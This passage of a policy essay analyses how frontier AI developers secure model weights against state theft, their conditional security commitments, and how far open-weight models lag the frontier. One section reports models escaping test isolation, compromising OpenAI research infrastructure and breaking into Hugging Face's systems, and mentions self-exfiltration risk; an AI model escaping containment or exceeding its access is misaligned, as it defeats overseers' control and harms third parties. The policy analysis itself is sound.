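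He then proposes three measures: keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release. Weight security is not among them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. But Amodei, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), calls for strong security standards that protect weights, and for companies to work with the government against major attackers. He evidently considers guarding weights necessary but a lower priority than restricting chips.

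Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper with two scenarios for competition with China, says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes loopholes in its chip controls and curbs distillation. China would then not match models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, which Anthropic calls neck-and-neck. It expects such a close race to push companies into hasty releases and make governments reluctant to regulate.

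One of the best-known advocates of an American lead treats a few months as close to no lead at all, which is awkward for anyone who thinks even a short lead is worth protecting. A short lead might still be worth keeping because it can grow. Weight security would also be worth more if Anthropic's other policies succeeded. If chip controls and action against distillation widened the gap to 18 months, each stolen model would save the thief up to 18 months instead of six, and chip controls would give a rival more reason to steal.

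Amodei's June essay compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities such a lead concerns, how large it has to be, and how a small advantage in a model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. Anthropic's 2028 paper argues that a government can field a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks. That would explain how a short lead could matter, but not how much. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic also competes with Chinese models, as reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

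A lead might also help in negotiations. According to the blog Noahpinion, China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, answers that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. These views are compatible if the United States offers to give up part of its advantage in return for an agreement. Amodei's proposal to seek coordination while keeping chip controls offers less than that. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry, in a first reaction, called his September essay further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony.

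### Theft that a state can repeat

A state that steals one model catches up with the leader only until the leader trains a better one, but a state with continuing access takes each new model as it appears. If its own laboratories are six months behind, that access keeps it six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. On this argument, security preserves the gap for as long as the competition lasts, so counting only a single six-month delay understates the value of security.

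Repeated theft would also leave the leader without a lead it could use to slow down. A company that is six months ahead of a rival can delay its next model by six weeks and stay ahead. But a thief that already has the company's best model can use those six weeks to train the stolen weights further, and might pull ahead if it has the chips and the skill. Alexander considers today's open-weight models less frightening than he once feared because people who have the weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory can. The same limit would hold back many thieves, though probably not China's best laboratories.

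The argument holds only if the state keeps its access or finds a new way in for each theft. Intruders from intelligence services often go unnoticed for years, which supports the argument. But each theft requires transferring terabytes again, which gives the developer another chance to notice and close the route before the next one. Security that is too weak to prevent a first theft may therefore still prevent permanent access, and good detection might achieve much of that without full SL5 protection.

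A subtler objection is that a lasting gap matters in some contests and not in others. A weapons programme might need a series of ever better models to finish a design. If it gets each one six months late, the delays don't add up, and it finishes about six months late. It may lose even less time if factories and test sites hold it up more than AI does. In a continuing contest, such as hacking and defending networks, the side with better models has an advantage for as long as the gap lasts. The repeated-theft argument is therefore strong for cyber operations and the general balance of power, but weak for a single weapons project.

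### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model only on its own machines can respond to a newly discovered danger by adding a filter, retraining the model or shutting it down. Amodei's July statement makes this point about open-weight models, whose weights nobody can withdraw after release, and the same point applies equally to a stolen copy.

The point matters if some dangers come to light late, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they do. In a note to his June essay, Amodei writes that companies following fixed lists of safety requirements tend to put most of their effort into things that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks were never on the list. A developer may therefore not know what dangers a stolen model poses at the time of the theft.

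Being able to withdraw a model helps only while nobody else offers the same capability. If a company publishes an equally capable open-weight model five months after a theft, there will soon be thousands of copies that nobody can recall, and the stolen copy will make little difference. The theft's irreversibility then adds to the harm only if the danger emerges within those five months. This is the best objection to the argument, and it depends on companies continuing to publish models that strong. Anthropic's 2028 paper notes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models private. If that continues, the ability to withdraw a closed model will stay valuable for longer.

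Supporters of open weights would answer that openness has benefits to weigh against the risk. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter Amodei was answering, notes that open-source software let developers everywhere study, modify and improve each other's code. Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Whoever is right about published models, a state that steals weights in secret gives outside researchers nothing to study. But the state has reason to keep its copy from terrorists and rival states, so a secret theft exposes the world to fewer attackers than publication would.

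## The view that strong security pays only when all leading developers adopt it

A state that wants the weights of a frontier model needs only one copy. If three companies have models of about the same ability, the state can steal from whichever one guards its weights least, so heavy security spending by one company mostly shifts the theft to another. On this view, security strong enough to stop a state is worth having only once every leading developer has it. Anthropic and Google have both written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks.

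Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but Google believes these recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field follows them. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety measures of every kind. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others trained and released models without them, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

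Google's point is about whether security works, while Anthropic's is mostly about the burden on the company that adopts it. Either problem can arise without the other. A company with a clear lead has no equally capable rival for a thief to target instead, so its security works even if no other company has any, though it may lose its lead by paying for that security. If strong security took few resources, a company in a close race could adopt it without falling behind, but a state could still get the capability from someone else.

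### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic started from nearly the opposite position. In its first policy, in September 2023, it publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it repeated the promise in May 2025. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise came with a commitment to pause development. But from October 2024 the policy also had a footnote under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

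Anthropic added the threshold for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025, in a revision it describes as a minor update (Anthropic, 2026). It expected the threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which would have meant security against theft by states. The footnote applied to this threshold too, so a rival's carelessness could have been a reason to require less.

Two months later the company narrowed the security standard for the level below, ASL-3. The standard already didn't cover theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic now also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any employee compromised by a state. It reasoned that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft.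 It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights hardly changed the risk. The other danger at this level came from models that could automate junior AI research. For that danger, Anthropic mainly feared sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

This reasoning works for an employee who sells a copy to one buyer, but less well for one who posts the file online, because everyone then has an unguarded model at once. It also doesn't justify ignoring insiders at the higher threshold, where the only danger is that a state gets a copy, since recruiting an employee is an obvious way to get one.

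In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which separates what the company expects to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Security against states is now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company fears that careless developers could race ahead of a careful one that has paused. It concedes that this had not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

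Anthropic also gave up fixed lists of controls for future models because it had found such lists too rigid. It now thinks a developer should instead make a strong argument that its models are safe, naming the attackers it has considered. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a strong argument may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to judge these arguments, ideally under national regulations that countries try to harmonise.

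### Where Anthropic recommends SL4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to have still been current in mid-November. For two of its four capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

One threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. The team must be able to carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes.

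This threshold roughly takes the place of the old one for state programmes, but it omits nuclear and radiological weapons and doesn't refer to states. A model that greatly helped a government's warhead designers would not cross it. The other SL4 threshold mentions weapons development as one of several fields in which a model might automate research, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

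A model crosses that research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if overall AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, models gain the equivalent of nine times the computing power. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one and gain the equivalent of 9 × 9, or 81, times the computing power.

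At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue that stealing its weights won't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by the most powerful states. SL4 looks too low for that, because it is meant to withstand a state's standard operations, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be among the few targets that states give top priority. Anthropic says only that its standard would "likely" mean SL4.

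The qualification comes with a rule that developers should base their security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, presumably because a member that stole a model would still have to run it with safeguards. If China and the United States both joined, their companies could prepare for weaker attackers than if China stayed out.

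But the regime would have to bind states as well as AI companies, because an intelligence service may want weights for purposes that its country's companies have promised to avoid. A government could also sign sincerely and change its mind later, and developers would then need years to build the security that the agreement had made unnecessary. The rule makes sense if inspectors can check what states do with AI, but relying on a government's word alone would be dangerous.

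Anthropic's own commitments are more modest. To guard against new chemical and biological weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and share advice on detecting such threats with policymakers. For automated research, it will fund "moonshot" projects that look for unconventional ways to protect systems against the best-resourced attackers. It will also log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026, and they may eventually produce state-proof security, but they do not protect the weights in the meantime.

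*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November securities filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

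Anthropic has therefore reached the point at which it thinks the whole industry should have SL4 security, but it hasn't promised to have it itself. The same filing shows a problem with waiting for thresholds. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A developer that waits until it crosses a threshold to start building security will be late, and it will be even later if it doesn't notice the crossing.

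### Decisions that lean on what rivals do

A developer that thinks AI is becoming dangerous across the industry may still argue that its own next model will add little risk, because competitors already offer similar models. Anthropic allows itself to use this marginal-risk argument under certain conditions. If it judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high and proceeds partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

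If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve it alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to hold the company to its mission, must also explicitly agree. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model accounts for only a small share of the total risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the August 2026 report's coverage of both kinds of risk. He also notes that the trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

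These conditions make the argument slower and more embarrassing to use, but they don't rule it out. A board that believes rivals are just as dangerous can still approve one model after another.

By contrast, an appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and release as long as necessary, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
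- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything.

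None of these commitments covers the case that originally worried Anthropic, in which rivals are close behind and some of them are careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause. The first commitment also depends heavily on the word "soon", which the policy doesn't define. If six months counts as soon, the commitment will hardly ever apply to a developer with a six-month lead, even though that lead is what a thief would be after.

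### Google's levels, threshold by threshold

Google ties its recommendations more closely to RAND's scale, although it adopts only the goals of each RAND level, not its specific measures. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, also introduces an intermediate level, "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. It may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups, and staff on call at all hours to respond to break-ins.

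| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the attackers who gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation can reduce the harm, so the cost of more security to innovation is probably not justified |
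| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, when used for that purpose | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, but much of the speed comes from the systems and working methods around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4, by the field as a whole | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities, possibly with no effective defence |

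Google's weapons threshold covers help to weaker attackers, but it has no threshold for help to state weapons programmes. It justifies security level 2+ by saying that weak attackers are bad at stealing weights. Matching security to the threat in this way is sensible, but a model that helped weak attackers a lot would often help states too, and states are good at stealing weights. To conclude that level 2+ is enough, Google has to assume that states would gain little from the model or would have got the capability anyway.

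Google makes the argument from resilience in its entry on cyberattacks. It expects a state to be interested but recommends no more than 2+, because defenders can adapt. The exploits and repairs of autumn 2026 give that argument mixed support, since defenders adapted, but under great strain.

Google recommends SL4 only for models that could automate AI research, and expects it to hinder innovation substantially. It regards its recommended levels as the minimum that all frontier developers should apply, and does not say that it will adopt SL4 if other developers do not. It does say that its own security may often exceed the recommended levels in practice.

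Google may also lower a recommendation, for example when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because then "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited". This is plainly right if the public models are open-weight, but less clearly so if they are closed and offered only through a service. The service keeps its safeguards in place, so a state that wants to remove them still has to steal weights, and a rival's weaker security helps only if the state can get past it. Google's reasoning therefore assumes a theft that may not have happened, though it may often hold in practice, since RAND's experts doubted that the weakest security would stop a serious state operation.

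Google's rules for accepting risk contain a broader exception. Google can judge a model's security adequate below the recommended level, for example if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. A company could therefore keep its weights at SL2+ while recommending SL4 to everyone, as long as comparable models were no better protected. Google can also publish the weights if it considers the benefits greater than the risks.

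### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has not made security conditional on industry-wide adoption in the way Google has. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities at two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI cannot deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A post from that month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

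OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI limited this clause when introducing it, saying it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rival's release triggers OpenAI's clause, whereas Google can compare its security with that of existing models.

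The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The rewrite came after OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards.

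The Hugging Face incident shows that the collective argument does not cover security against a developer's own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models got around the controls meant to isolate them during tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure along the way. Controls that stop a model from getting out or copying its own weights protect the public whether or not any rival has them. Google also lists protection against a model that tries to steal itself as a benefit of weight security. A developer that delays stronger security because states can steal from another developer also delays part of its protection against its own models.

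OpenAI's proposals for slowing AI development come closer to the positions of the other two. The company wants leading laboratories to act together and governments to change the laboratories' incentives. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas common rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI nonetheless paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own, and described the decision as harmful to its competitive position.

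### Pointing to one another

The obvious criticism is that clauses like these let every developer excuse itself by pointing to the others. Suppose three companies have similar models, all at SL3. The first decides that SL4 would achieve little, because a state could steal weights from the second or third instead. The other two reason the same way. Each is right about its own situation, but as a result the state can steal from any of them. If all three had moved to SL4, each would have been right to say that its security did some good.

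Whether conditional promises can move the three companies from SL3 to SL4 depends on what each company wants. If each would gladly pay for SL4 once the others had it, because the money would then buy real protection, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. A promise to act if the others do is useful in such a game, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is a promise of this kind. But that commitment takes effect only after a competitor has shown strong safety measures. If all three companies made the same promise and waited for evidence, all three could stay at SL3 indefinitely.

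Suppose instead that each company would rather save the money and research time even if the others adopted SL4. All three may still prefer a world in which they all have SL4, but each gains by breaking an agreement to adopt it, so someone has to enforce the agreement. Anthropic's fear of losing ground suggests that it sees at least part of the problem this way. Its recommendation that outside bodies judge all relevant developers follows from that view.

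In either case, companies need to know how well their rivals protect their weights. This is hard to find out, because good security depends partly on keeping the details from attackers, and a company may not know its own weaknesses. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. An inspector who examined every company could report each one's security level without publishing the details. Without such an inspector, companies will have to guess, and a developer that wants to avoid the expense of strong security has an incentive to guess that its rivals' security is weak.

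Another objection to Anthropic's rewrite, which Mowshowitz makes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. One of the people who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, by having them say in advance that a given model would be unsafe to train without specific protections. A requirement that applies only when rivals meet it puts much less pressure on a company's engineers. Anthropic's substitute is a public roadmap of goals. The company grades itself on these goals and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it is missing them.

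The company mainly replies that the old promise would have failed when it mattered, because a careful developer that paused would have lost influence over the others without making the public safer. Amodei adds that competition can also improve safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic voluntarily gave outside evaluators employee-like access, and he notes that a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry.

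Setting an example works best for practices that outsiders can see. Recruits can ask whether a company lets in evaluators, but can't easily compare how two companies isolate their weights. If a good example spreads, a company that adopts SL4 first gains more than its own protection, which weakens a little the argument that strong security is worthwhile only when all leading developers adopt it. Delay also weakens that argument a little, because a company can sometimes act before its rivals do, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay was meant to give it time to strengthen safeguards, and Amodei said it could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

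Legislation would remove the excuse for the companies it covered. A June 2026 proposal from Anthropic (2026) would apply binding rules to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from how a company stores a model, which would cover theft. These thresholds would include the largest American developers, but an American law could not make a company in China secure its weights.

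How much that matters depends on who the thief is. A Chinese company cannot secure its model against the Chinese government, which would not need to steal it anyway. If China is the thief, only the security of foreign developers matters, and a strong Chinese model is one way the capability spreads without theft. For North Korea, a badly guarded Chinese model would be one more target. American companies worry most about China, and for that attacker "all leading developers" is a shorter list. An agreement among a few American companies and Google's laboratories abroad might cover most of it.

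Timing also limits the argument, which applies only while several companies have a capability and open-weight models don't. Suppose one company reaches a dangerous capability in January, two others reach it in March, and an open-weight model matches them in July. Until March, a state can steal the capability only from the first company, so that company's security matters however careless the others are. From March to July, the argument applies because the state can steal from whichever of the three is least secure. After July, it has no need to steal the capability. The argument therefore covers more of the time before open-weight models catch up when the leading companies are closer together and open-weight models are further behind.

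## How far rivals lag behind the frontier, and what sets the gap

How long a stolen model keeps its value depends on how far the state's alternatives to theft lag behind it. Those alternatives are open-weight models and whatever the state's own laboratories build. The leading American companies are nearly level with one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for October 23 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of ability, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. But a state would have to steal any of these models to have it without its safeguards.

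Researchers usually measure a lag by taking a follower's newest model and finding how long ago the leader first did equally well. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match today's best model, which is also the time it would gain by stealing that model. This gap can't be observed yet. It equals the backward-looking gap only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress. When the leader's recent advances are hard to copy, the measured lag understates how much time a thief would gain.

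### General ability

Epoch AI bases its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months and about seven points behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and eight points.

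For each day of the later period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so they recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open-weight models. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, because a five-month period contains few important releases and one late model could account for the rise.

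*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release or until another follower overtakes it, so lags measured at launch are shorter than the lag on an average day.

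In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each opened by a closed model, and find that the time open-weight models took to match that model halved with each era. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which work through long tasks on their own, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six.

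This is compatible with Epoch AI's steadier figures. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match a fixed target, and by then the leaders have released better models. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. Epoch AI's measure is closer to what a state would gain by stealing the newest model, because it tracks the distance to the newest model.

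The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has measured longer lags. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI uses a statistical method from school exams, which assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them. Fitting all the results together gives each model one score, even when some tasks are much harder than others. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

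### Hacking skills

Hacking is the dangerous skill that testers have measured best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test, which gave different results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

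AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model at hacking in its time. A state planning real attacks would care more about long operations like these than about isolated tasks, but AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill or fails to keep track of a long plan.

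The two tests together give AISI's range of four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the range had been six to ten months. By October 2026, though, Barry put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier on an Epoch AI index built from hacking tests alone. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

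Kimi K3 gave an early indication of how far China lags in hacking. In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking and found it well behind. Their 41 exploit tasks use real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts. The best models managed to run arbitrary code, the worst outcome for a victim, on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

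On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An open-weight model could therefore occasionally take over a small, badly defended network only about three months after Mythos Preview first did so, but it still could not write the strongest kind of exploit. Neither institute used these results to estimate the lag in months.

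| Measured by | Follower | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
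| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | General index | 3 months; 6 months |

### Chemistry and biology

None of these measurements shows how far rivals lag in the chemistry, biology or nuclear physics that a weapons programme would need. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other capabilities. The biology section of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers only how readily the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed.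 Using external data, it puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it gives no separate figure for those skills.

CAISI's general science tests come closest. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a harder set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%. These scores may understate how far open-weight models lag in science, because both tests are public and the first leaves little room for a better model to score higher. On a private test that requires rewriting whole programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Designing a weapon is more like the programming test than the exam questions, because it is a long project with many steps that depend on one another.

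The lag varies by field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models are about seven months behind even at working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture. For weapons science, the general figure of four months is a guess, and probably too low, because so much of the useful knowledge is secret.

### Unreleased models and public benchmarks

Epoch AI and Raschka both compare publicly available models, and both warn that laboratories may have had better ones earlier. A thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider that Anthropic's Mythos may have finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable's original score 175 days after that release. If Mythos was already that good in February, Ergo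 was 289 days behind rather than 175.

Followers also test their models before releasing them, and a government may be able to use models its own laboratories have not yet released. If a Chinese laboratory waits as long as an American one to release a model, the delays cancel out for the Chinese government. But for a country that depends on downloads, the American company's delay is part of the head start that a theft would give.

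Public benchmarks understate how far rivals lag behind the frontier. A developer that knows what a test looks like can train its model on thousands of similar tasks, which improves the score more than the underlying skill. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. It was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which include private ones and which CAISI chose before seeing any results. A study posted on an online forum found a similar difference, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

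Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it. Interconnects also suggests that the best-known public index misrepresents the true frontier and that open models are no closer to it than before. No public benchmark includes the problems a weapons programme works on, so lags of six to eight months are probably a better guide to what such a programme would gain than the three months on Raschka's index.

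### The same lag with a wider difference in ability

A lag in months measures how far apart two models are in time, but not how much they differ in capability. If the frontier improves by r points a month and a follower is L months behind, the follower trails by r × L points. When progress speeds up, the capability gap grows even if L stays the same.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or just under one point a month. Claude Fable 5 scored 163 in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, as Bogaart and colleagues reported, which is a rise of about 2.2 points a month. A follower six months behind would trail by under six points at the earlier pace and by about 13 at the later one. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact figures are unreliable,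 but progress fairly clearly sped up.

CAISI's scores are easier to translate into practical terms, because every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. On a job with ten such steps in a row, GPT-5.5 would succeed about half the time and DeepSeek's model about one time in a thousand.

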